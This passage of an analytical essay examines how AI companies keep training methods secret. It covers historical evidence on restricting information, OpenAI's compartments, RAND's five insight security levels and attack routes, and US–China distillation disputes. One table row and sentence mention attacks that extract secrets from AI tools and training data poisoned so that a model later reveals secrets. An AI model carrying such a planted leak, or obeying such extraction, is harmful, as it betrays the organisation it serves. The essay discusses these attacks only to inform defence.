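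The program did keep information out of print. New technical words from the secret patents spread through books and other patents only after the secrecy orders ended. Foreign governments may still have had the inventions, since spies had no reason to publish them. In 1944, for example, Julius Rosenberg gave the Soviets a proximity fuze, one of the most closely guarded American weapons of the war.

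*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies scientists who were cut off from enemy countries' research by the First World War and then by a postwar boycott of German scientists. The share of citations to recent work from the other side fell by about 85 percent. American biochemists had relied heavily on foreign research, and American biologists on domestic research. After 1914, the biochemists published about 30 percent fewer papers in leading journals, relative to the biologists.

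Losing access to the best 1 percent of papers hurt at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3 or 5 percent. The most productive scientists also lost the most. The war disrupted much else, but the result held after controlling for conditions in each country group and field, and after excluding chemists, many of whom had gone to work on poison gas. The study can't show how much harm a milder barrier would do. Biochemists lost contact with whole countries for years, while researchers at rival AI companies still read the same public papers.

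Heidi Williams's 2013 study examined human genes that a private company, Celera, sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera restricted the data through contracts until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which took at most about two years. Williams found that Celera's genes attracted 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development than comparable genes, and that the difference persisted after the data became free. Celera's genes could have been less interesting to begin with, though Williams found a similar pattern when she followed the same genes over time.

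Bhaven Sampat and Williams found in 2019 that patents on genes had no measurable effect of this kind. Patents publish the information and restrict its use, while Celera's contracts restricted access to it. Two studies are limited evidence, but they suggest that keeping knowledge away from people does more harm than charging for it.

All three studies measure the effects of restricting information between organizations. None measures the effects of compartmentalizing staff within one organization, which is the question that matters most for an AI company. The closest thing to evidence on this comes from the companies in Gross's data that had government research contracts. They could ask permission to share secret inventions with others who needed them, and Gross found no detectable loss of later citations to their patents. These companies also had a guaranteed customer, which may partly explain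 the result.

### Fast work behind a wall

Some secret projects have moved quickly. Lockheed's Skunk Works, a small division that Clarence "Kelly" Johnson set up in 1943, built the prototype of America's first operational jet fighter in 143 days. It first flew the U-2 spy plane about eight months after the government approved the project. Johnson's rules gave the project manager nearly complete control and restricted the number of people involved "in an almost vicious manner". Designers worked next to the people building the aircraft. Secrecy kept outsiders away, including most of the officials who would normally have asked for reports and changes.

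Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) describes Renaissance Technologies, a very profitable investment firm, as strictly secretive toward outsiders but almost entirely open with its staff, who could read every line of the trading system's code and improve any part of it. This openness gave Renaissance good reason to worry about how much two researchers knew when they left for a rival in 2003, and it sued.

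These successes support keeping a team's work secret from outsiders much more than keeping secrets within the team. They are also the cases people choose to write about. The Navy's A-12 Avenger II, a stealth aircraft that two other companies began developing in 1988, ran late and overweight, and the government canceled it in January 1991. The companies claimed in court that they had needed stealth know-how from earlier secret programs and that officials had withheld it. The courts could not examine the claim without exposing military secrets, and in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides roughly where they had been before the lawsuit. Nobody has publicly established whether the claim was true.

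Even Skunk Works depended on open research. Its engineers designed the F-117's shape using equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in 1962.

### What carries over to AI research

A rough calculation shows what compartments could do for an AI company. Suppose 600 researchers know a complete training recipe and each has a one in a thousand chance per year of leaking what they know. The chance that the recipe gets out within a year is

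$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 45\%.$$

Suppose 600 people work on a recipe, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking what they know. If the recipe is divided into ten parts, with 59 people assigned to each and ten coordinators who see everything, the chance that somebody leaks something is still 45 percent. But only 69 people know any given part, so each part has about a 7 percent chance of getting out, and the chance that a coordinator leaks the whole recipe is 1 percent.

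The leak rate is a guess, and a competent spy would target the coordinators. Rivals can also hire one person from each group. Still, compartments should make most leaks smaller, even if they don't make them rarer.

Ten coordinators probably couldn't coordinate the work, because AI methods affect one another. In the *MoRE* router, for example, a change to the starting values also shifted the best learning rate. Hugging Face's engineers found their bad random seeds because they knew how an earlier model had scored at the same stage. An engineer who received only the approved settings, without the history behind them, would be in much the same position as the staff at Oak Ridge. The settings would work until something happened that whoever chose them hadn't foreseen. Brundage similarly warns that compartments leave fewer "eyeballs" on each research problem.

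I think an AI company's core researchers are mostly in the position of the Los Alamos scientists, and the separation that worked for Oak Ridge's machine operators would suit people outside the core. Contractors who grade a model's answers don't need to know how training uses the grades, and data center builders don't need to know the training recipe. Within the core, Groves's conditions for the colloquium look easy to copy, since a researcher can usually debug a training run without knowing the launch date or which projects management will fund next year.

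Requiring formal clearances for everyone would work poorly at American AI companies because, as Brundage notes, too many of their important researchers are not citizens. Groves's treatment of Oppenheimer also suggests that managers will make exceptions for the people they need most, who also tend to know the most.

How quickly exceptions are granted may matter as much as the rules. In Feynman's account, a colonel took five minutes to decide that Oak Ridge could learn about neutrons. Lifting a patent secrecy order during the war required four agencies to agree, which took two to six months. An AI researcher who has to wait that long to see another team's results will probably either give up on the idea or ask a friend on that team informally.

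## How do AI companies protect research secrets now, and what would stronger protection take?

AI companies already compartmentalize their research, but they say little in public about how. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed employees talking to reporters and from a few interviews with executives.

### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its internal security. The changes began in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes a system called "tenting", used for projects including o1, in which employees could see a project's information only if managers had "read them in". McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, adds that only people cleared for o1 could discuss it in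 shared office space.

Some staff found the tents hard to work with. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". This hurt both research and security, because an engineer who needed one fact about o1 either went without it or learned the whole project and became one more person who could leak all of it. OpenAI later began telling people only about the parts they needed.

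The newspaper also described fingerprint scanners, computers that never connect to the internet, and a rule that internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* also mentions closer vetting of staff.

OpenAI's own statement was much vaguer. A spokesperson said the company was "investing heavily" in security and privacy, as City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports. The company said it was not responding to any specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, but the reports link the speed-up to OpenAI's belief that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Tents can't prevent distillation, because a rival can do it with just a customer account.

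According to 2026 reports, OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT to help enforce its rules. When a news article reveals internal matters, the security team reportedly gives the text to this system, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system then lists the files and channels that contain the information, and who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* attributes this to a report in The Information, which relied on one source, and says it's unclear whether the system has caught anyone. Because the search has to start from something published, it wouldn't detect a rival quietly using a stolen method.

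Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who, it said, had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, an outside group that tests AI models (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI says the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) connects the case to questions about independent testing of AI.

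### Anthropic and the others

In Patel's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei said that Anthropic told people about a given compute multiplier only if they needed to know it. Very few people could therefore leak all the multipliers, though more could leak one. Anthropic had introduced these measures over the previous few months, and Amodei encouraged other companies to copy them. He declined to say much more because the details could help a thief.

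Amodei told Patel that a state that made Claude's weights its top priority would succeed in stealing them. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's later account of its security, is about protecting weights and doesn't settle whether the company has kept the 2023 rule as it has grown.

Less is public about the other leading companies, and most of it concerns hiring, departures and what staff tell outsiders. Google DeepMind pays some departing researchers to stay out of the industry and holds back some papers. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, made job candidates leave their phones in a signal-blocking container before entering its offices.

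Court cases provide more evidence of what individual engineers can access. If xAI's allegation that Li copied its entire source code is true, one engineer working on reinforcement learning and post-training could read all the company's code in the summer of 2025, and xAI had no tents, at least for code.

### Why fewer holders help

The leak calculation for compartments also shows what a shorter list of holders is worth. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance that it survives the year is

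$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1 percent, a secret held by 200 people has a 13 percent chance of surviving, and one held by 20 people has an 82 percent chance. For small $p$, the survival probability is close to $e^{-np}$, so it depends almost entirely on the product $np$. Cutting the number of holders tenfold therefore helps about as much as making each holder ten times less likely to leak, and a company can count holders far more easily than it can measure their trustworthiness.

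The 1 percent is a guess, but one executive's impression implies a figure in the same range. Amodei told Patel that a 1,000-person company in which everyone knows every secret is guaranteed to have a leaker. If "guaranteed" means a 99 percent chance within a year, each person's chance of leaking that year is about half a percent.

The table's last column accounts for both leaks and independent discovery. It assumes that rivals would find the idea on their own at a combined rate of one discovery per year, as in the earlier model of rediscovery.

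| People who know | Survives a year, $p$ = 1% | Survives a year, $p$ = 0.1% | Average time alone with the idea, $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 1 month |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 4 months |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 8 months |
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 10 months |
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% | 11 months |

Cutting the number of people who know an idea from 200 to 20 keeps it from rivals for six months longer. Cutting it from 20 to zero would add only two more months, because with 20 people rivals are already more likely to discover the idea themselves than to hear about it.

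The formula leaves out former employees, who still know what they learned. At OpenAI's reported retention rate, a group kept at 20 people will have shared the secret with at least 26 people after two years. The formula also ignores that leaks can have a common cause. If all 20 holders keep their notes on one server and a hacker has a 20 percent chance of breaking into it, the secret has at most an 80 percent chance of staying secret, however loyal the holders are. Limiting the number of people who know a secret therefore isn't enough without protecting the places and systems where they work.

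### Forty-four ways in

RAND's framework covers both people and systems. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed remotely. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for which attackers and how well particular defenses would work. The researchers compared the two sets of judgments to see where a proposed level of security was too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts individually.

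The result was a list of 44 attack routes in nine categories.

| Category | Routes | In general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 3 | Exploiting flaws in software |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking staff out of passwords, or finding exposed ones |
| Undermining access control | 2 | Defeating the login system itself |
| Bypassing access control | 2 | Finding wrong settings or a less secure copy |
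| AI-specific routes | 5 | Attacking machine-learning software, or getting secrets out of AI tools |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, elicitation |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Cameras, microphones, wiretaps |
| Physical access | 9 | Stolen devices, break-ins, looking over a shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Compromising vendors or outside code |

Thirty-eight of the routes come from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. The six new ones are former employees, elicitation, shoulder surfing, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoned training data that makes a model reveal secrets later. Most of these exist because people can see a method or say it aloud. A hidden camera may be all someone needs to steal a training recipe from a whiteboard, but it can't record a model's weights, so it is at most one step in a longer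 operation to steal them.

The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the routes, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and tampered open-source software. These routes work because defenders make mistakes, so a company can close many of them without unusual technology.

### The five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to stop a stronger attacker.

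| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| ISL2 | Professional who picks easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| ISL4 | Leading state-backed group on a routine operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| ISL5 | Top cyber power on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

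Insiders have far less money than the other attackers at ISL3, but they start with access. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and the matching protections for weights. The researchers illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr. Chen, on a different team, is deciding which data to prioritize and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

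In a company with no protection, Dr. Chen asks a colleague a question on Slack. He answers by pasting the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Afterward, nobody knows how many copies exist.

ISL1 is ordinary good practice, such as logins that require a second proof of identity, software that detects intruders, and private versions of AI tools for internal testing. Dr. Chen's message is now encrypted and logged, but she and every other employee can still read all of the training team's files, so a thief needs only one stolen password to read them too.

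ISL2 closes the gaps that opportunists look for. The company encrypts its devices, manages employees' phones, limits access by job, trains staff in what not to discuss, and follows a set procedure when people leave. It also protects whistleblowers, which matters more as a company gets stricter about leaks. Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it, though this depends on managers' judgment. For example, Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the training team's leader. The leader sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, but not the full recipe, because Dr. Chen doesn't need it.

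At ISL3 the company turns this habit into formal compartments with codewords, membership lists and separate confidentiality agreements, and its software enforces the boundaries. The training team's compartment is called ALPINE and Dr. Chen's is called SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary without the sensitive details and sends it to SUMMIT through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. One alert means little, but an insider who gathers material from many compartments will trigger many of them.

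ISL3 also bans USB drives and personal devices, and it requires screening new hires, monitoring for unusual behavior, and controlling copying and screenshots on work computers. These measures fit the known insider cases well. Software that tracks copying and uploads might have caught Ding, the former Google engineer, at several points.

At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Two ALPINE members must approve Dr. Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a unique mark. If she quotes from it in a new document, the operating system applies the same export limits to that document. Staff work on the most sensitive methods on computers without internet access, and they can't use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. The company also restricts international travel, requires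 staff to report relationships that could expose them to pressure, reviews their publications and social media, and screens them as they leave secure areas.

ISL5 separates the compartments physically. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, and her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it over on a storage device. Staff on the most sensitive work need government clearance or an equivalent, can't do that work from home, and may have to live on site. A spy would have to recruit someone in each compartment.

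OpenAI's reported measures don't match any one level. Tents resemble the compartments of ISL3, while fingerprint scanners and offline computers belong to ISL4. But the levels are cumulative, so a company needs more than a few ISL4 measures to reach ISL4, and the press reports mention none of that level's rules on travel or relationships.

Compartments suit Dr. Chen's case because she knows exactly what to ask and a short summary answers it. Hugging Face's engineers found their faulty random seeds by comparing results with an older model, a comparison nobody would have requested without already suspecting a problem. At ISL1, Dr. Chen might have come across something similar while reading the training team's files. At ISL2 and above, she would have to rely on someone on that team thinking to tell her.

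### Canary traps

One ISL4 measure, the canary trap, aims to identify leakers. The company gives each person or team a slightly different version of a document and then watches for those versions elsewhere. If one turns up at a rival or in the press, the company knows whose copy it came from.

Giving each reader a different version of a document takes few changes. If the wording can go one of two ways in $k$ places, there are $2^k$ possible versions, so eight places are enough to tell 200 people apart.

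The changes are hard to choose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest slightly altering recipes or parameter settings, but a wrong setting, like the usual starting values in the *MoRE* router, can mislead honest colleagues as easily as a thief. Harmless changes, such as swapping the order of two unrelated steps, are safer. A completely fake recipe in a folder nobody has reason to open is safer still, and anyone who copies it is a suspect.

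Canary traps catch people who copy documents. They do much less against a researcher who explains a method from memory, because the explanation probably won't include the altered details. They also work only if the company sees the stolen version, which a rival, unlike a newspaper, would keep private. A trap would be more useful if a lawsuit forced the rival to hand over its code and logs, where an odd setting the company had planted would be strong evidence of copying.

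### Is the strongest protection worth its cost?

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, the need for compartments, and the danger from insiders, but they disagreed about ISL4 and ISL5. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states.

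The most disputed measures were those that would hurt productivity and company culture. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, supporters of strong security generally accepted that it would have major drawbacks, and those who stressed the drawbacks generally accepted that the threat was real. The two groups disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

In the example above, cutting the number of holders from 200 to 20 gave the company six more months as the only one with each idea. By a rough calculation, if the rules that achieve this also slow its research by 10 percent, the company loses 1.2 months of progress a year, which cancels the gain after five years. If they slow research by half, the gain is gone after one year. Going from 20 holders to none adds only two months, which a 10 percent slowdown cancels in 20 months.

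Stronger protection gains more for ideas that rivals are unlikely to find. If their combined rate of discovery is 0.1 per year instead of one, going from 20 holders to none extends the average time the company has the idea to itself, on paper, from 40 months to ten years. So ISL4 could make sense for a handful of obscure or dangerous methods at a company that keeps everything else at ISL2 or ISL3. The framework allows this, and it also allows a company to protect its weights more strongly than its methods.

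Brundage would put most of the effort into weights. He uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that companies can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts much of the doomers' case, including that a company couldn't accept security that halved its speed or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. But he points out that people do protect some very valuable things that they also need to use, such as nuclear weapons and the private keys that secure online commerce. He also thinks governments and companies could share the cost of common tools, such as secure software that lets staff use a model without access to its weights.

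Brundage's examples suit weights much better than methods, and he would probably agree. Almost nobody needs to read a private key or a weight file, so a machine can use it for them, but a researcher can't improve a training recipe without understanding it. Shared tools could make file tracking and access lists cheaper, which would help with ISL3, but they can't replace conversations between researchers. Brundage says only that some methods are probably worth protecting for a while.

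Secure buildings, vetting programs and separate suppliers can take years to set up, and some may need government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend that companies expecting to need ISL4 or ISL5 start on them early, even if they may never use them. That seems sensible, since planning a secure building slows research much less than working in one.

### What nobody has tested

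The levels rest on expert judgment. The researchers used documented incidents to decide which attacks were realistic, but nobody has tested the levels by building a company to each one and attacking it. Of the 20 participants, the study lists four in security engineering, four in security leadership and only one in AI research. The group was therefore well placed to judge how thieves operate, but much less able to judge how much compartments would slow down a research team.

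Companies could run some of the missing tests by planting a fake training recipe, hiring outside teams with the budgets of the first three attackers, and recording how long each team took to get the recipe under different rules. The human routes worried the experts most, but they would be harder to test because a company can't reasonably bribe or seduce its own staff.

The slowdown from compartments would be easier to measure. A company could record how long requests like Dr. Chen's take to answer, how many people give up waiting, and how often one team repeats an experiment that had already failed in another, both before and after it introduces compartments. It could then replace the 10 percent in the calculation above with a measured figure.

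## How much does secrecy about methods matter between the United States and China?

Companies keep their methods secret to stay ahead of competitors, and some American executives and researchers think American companies should also do so in the national interest. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which limits the compute Chinese developers can get. Effective compute also depends on methods, so leaks can undo part of the restrictions' effect. Suppose an American company has five times as much compute as a Chinese rival, and secret methods that make each unit of it three times as productive. Its effective compute is 15 times the rival's, but only five times if the methods leak.

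### The argument for secrecy

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that leaked methods could help China more than the chip controls held it back. He also argued that a company that alone accepts a 10 percent slowdown for better security may lose to its competitors, but that if they all accept it, the country keeps a lead it would otherwise lose to theft. This second argument assumes that nearly everything leaks now and that strong security would stop the leaks.

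In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, and he named reinforcement learning as a likely source of them. Seven months later, DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. But Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. If Chen was right, tighter security at OpenAI would not have kept DeepSeek from finding those ideas.

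Amodei wants the United States to have a lead because it would allow time for safety work. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that the country should aim to be two years ahead, the most he thought possible, and could use perhaps six months of that to make its systems safe. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, so a six-month delay would use up nearly the whole lead. On this view, even a few extra months are valuable.

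In Senate testimony in December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor the United States could control (Chhabra 2025, *Statement for the Record*). Chhabra also said that Chinese laboratories used distillation to make up for their lack of compute. None of the testimony's four recommendations was about protecting training methods.

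Chhabra also said that China "meaningfully lags only on compute" and credited it with a strong pool of researchers. If that is right, those researchers can probably work out many American methods themselves, and secrecy would delay them less than Aschenbrenner expected. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from restrictions on them.

### Methods that come from China

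DeepSeek published the details of how it worked around the chip controls in its December 2024 report on its V3 model. It trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed with slower connections to other chips to comply with the first American rules. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic between chips. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and bandwidth than the usual 16-bit ones. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could get around the slower connections, so this idea may not have been hard to find. He also said DeepSeek's release contained important innovations.

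American developers use Chinese methods too. In January 2026 Arcee AI, a small American company, released Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters. Its design includes gated attention, which lets each part of the attention mechanism learn to reduce its own output. Alibaba's Qwen team had published the technique in 2025 after training about 30 test models, and Arcee didn't have to pay for those experiments. Arcee also adapted DeepSeek's published method for balancing work among the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

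Outsiders can't tell how much the largest American companies borrow, because these companies no longer describe their designs. American secrecy can still be useful despite Chinese openness, since a country can keep its own methods private while reading everyone else's. But a company that publishes its own useful methods doesn't depend entirely on stolen ones. This openness may not last. Amodei pointed out that companies that give away their weights often stop once they need to make a profit.

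### The dispute over distillation

In July 2026, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). According to NDTV, Kratsios said that Moonshot had used the outputs to develop its K3 model and built a platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Amodei wrote a few days later that distillation let China partly evade the chip bans and get within a few months of the American frontier. Other researchers objected that the officials had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

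In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made a broader accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe a gray market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that hides users' identities. They also call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

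That last claim is hard to reconcile with the amount of data involved. Anthropic had earlier reported 16 million suspicious exchanges. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. Still, DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to teach its smaller models to reason like R1. So 16 million exchanges could greatly improve a model's post-training, but they couldn't replace the rest of its development.

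The advisory also has some odd details. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight came out after R1, and three of those (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August 2025 or later. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and build on. The agencies may have good secret evidence, but these details are a reason to be cautious about the rest of the advisory.

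Toner considers distillation only one factor among several. In April, five months before the advisory, she warned the Senate that policy aimed only at distillation could do harm, for example by diverting effort from detecting cyberattacks. She did not have access to whatever intelligence the agencies relied on.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations. In July it cited the short gap between releases of leading Chinese and American models as a sign that Chinese companies did not rely on copying (Global Times, *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026). This is weak evidence, because a developer can add distilled examples late in training. In September the ministry called distillation a common practice, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations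 on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Toner agrees that the technique is ordinary. But the American complaint is that Chinese companies broke the terms of service and evaded blocks, whereas DeepSeek's license expressly permits others to distill R1.

American companies have done more about distillation than the government has. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that it was unclear whether US laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage covered it. Two weeks earlier, senators had introduced a bill to address this. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. Anthropic, meanwhile, had stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had been one way to draw out Claude's reasoning.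 The three agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which could harm honest customers suspected by mistake.

The defenses against distillation seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that Z.AI's next flagship model was late partly because of these defenses. According to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026), Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If these accounts are right, distillation was helping both companies.

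Losing compute might hurt more. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. That same month, Z.AI released a smaller model and said a new design let it match models three to four times its size. If the claim holds up, the company was still finding new methods while copying got harder.

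### What is known about stolen methods

Copying a model's answers is different from stealing the recipe that produced it, and there is very little public evidence that Chinese companies have done the second. Toner listed three known thefts from the AI industry:

| Theft | What the thief took | Known link to a Chinese AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Employees' discussions of its technology | None; OpenAI's executives believed the hacker acted alone |
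| Google, 2022–2023 | Files on chips and large-scale training systems | Linwei Ding founded a company in China, but prosecutors didn't prove that it used the files |
| Mercor, 2026 | Four terabytes of data, much of it probably useful for training | Toner named none |

None of these cases shows a Chinese laboratory training a model with a stolen American method. Li's alleged copying of xAI's code involved a move to OpenAI, another American company.

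The lack of public cases doesn't show that theft is rare. Successful spies avoid notice, companies have reasons to keep quiet, and Fuchs confessed in 1950, more than four years after he had passed on the bomb's design. Lohn notes that China has used both recruitment programs and coercion to bring AI researchers home, and the knowledge in their heads would leave little trace. Toner recommended that the FBI and intelligence agencies look for emails and memos that might show how Chinese companies plan such efforts. Until the agencies publish evidence of that kind, any claim about whether China's progress rests on stolen methods is mostly a guess.

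### When secrecy would matter most

China's shortage of compute is much better documented. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and would remain far behind until at least 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the Horinger center's current capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

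One site can't represent a country, especially when Chinese companies also rent or smuggle American chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

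The table converts these ratios into months using the growth rates from the earlier lag measurements, fivefold a year for compute and threefold a year for methods. It covers two cases, one where Chinese developers learn American methods at once and one where they learn them a year late.

| American compute relative to Chinese | US lead if methods leak at once | US lead if methods stay secret for a year |
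|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 months behind | 2 months ahead |
| Equal | None | 5 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 8 months |
| 5 times | 7 months | 12 months |
| 14 times (Horinger and Colossus 2) | 12 months | 17 months |
| 25 times (Huawei and Nvidia) | 14 months | 19 months |

A year of secrecy adds about five months to the lead in every row. That is the whole lead when compute is equal, but only about a quarter of it when the United States has 25 times as much compute. With five times as much, the United States would be seven months ahead even if every method leaked at once. Chinese models have lagged by the same amount on average, so secrecy may have added little so far. But Chinese developers may also have used distillation to make up for methods they lacked, which would hide some of secrecy's effect.

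Secrecy would matter more if the chip controls failed. Chhabra told the Senate that China had added more than ten times as much electric capacity as the United States in 2024, so it could power very large clusters if it had the chips. Amodei thought Chinese chipmakers would probably need 10 to 15 years to catch up. If they caught up sooner, or if the United States relaxed its controls, methods could determine which country led.

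The five-month figure also depends on keeping methods from China for a full year, which is optimistic for ideas that Chinese researchers are already looking for. In the same calculation, a 10 percent slowdown in American research on methods shortens the American lead by half a month each year. Delaying China by a year would make up for ten years of that slowdown, while a three-month delay would make up for only two and a half. Aschenbrenner's trade-off is therefore worthwhile only if the secrets are hard to rediscover.

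Secrecy also matters more for methods that bring larger gains. At these growth rates, a method that makes training 1.2 times as efficient gives less than a month of lead, while a tenfold gain gives ten months, more than a fivefold advantage in compute would give. Reasoning models may have been a gain of about that size, but OpenAI's product showed everyone that the idea worked, and DeepSeek matched it in four months. The case for strict secrecy would be strongest for a tenfold gain that the product didn't reveal and that Chinese researchers weren't already pursuing.

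## Could a government classify or export-control AI methods?

So far, companies have mostly decided which AI methods to keep secret, but a government could try to decide for them. American law already restricts several kinds of technical knowledge, though Congress wrote none of these laws for AI training and each applies only under particular conditions. Officials could probably stop a company from sharing a method privately with foreigners, but they would have much more trouble stopping it from publishing the method.

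### Born secret

The strictest American secrecy law covers nuclear energy. Congress used the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to continue the Manhattan Project's rigid controls in peacetime, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a book on American classification. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which since 1954 has covered all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has specifically released the data.

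Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because no official has to classify it. A physicist who works out a new nuclear bomb design at home holds Restricted Data immediately, even if they have never seen a government document.

The Atomic Energy Act applies to AI only where a model contains nuclear information. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* suggests that an open model, or the part of its weights that stores such information, might be born secret if the public can retrieve the information. That would restrict the model but not the methods used to train it. Congress would have to pass a new law to restrict training methods the way the act restricts bomb designs.

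Nobody knows whether American courts would let the government ban publication of AI methods. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government asked a court for a prior restraint, an order that bars publication in advance. The courts are very reluctant to grant these, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused one against newspapers that were printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

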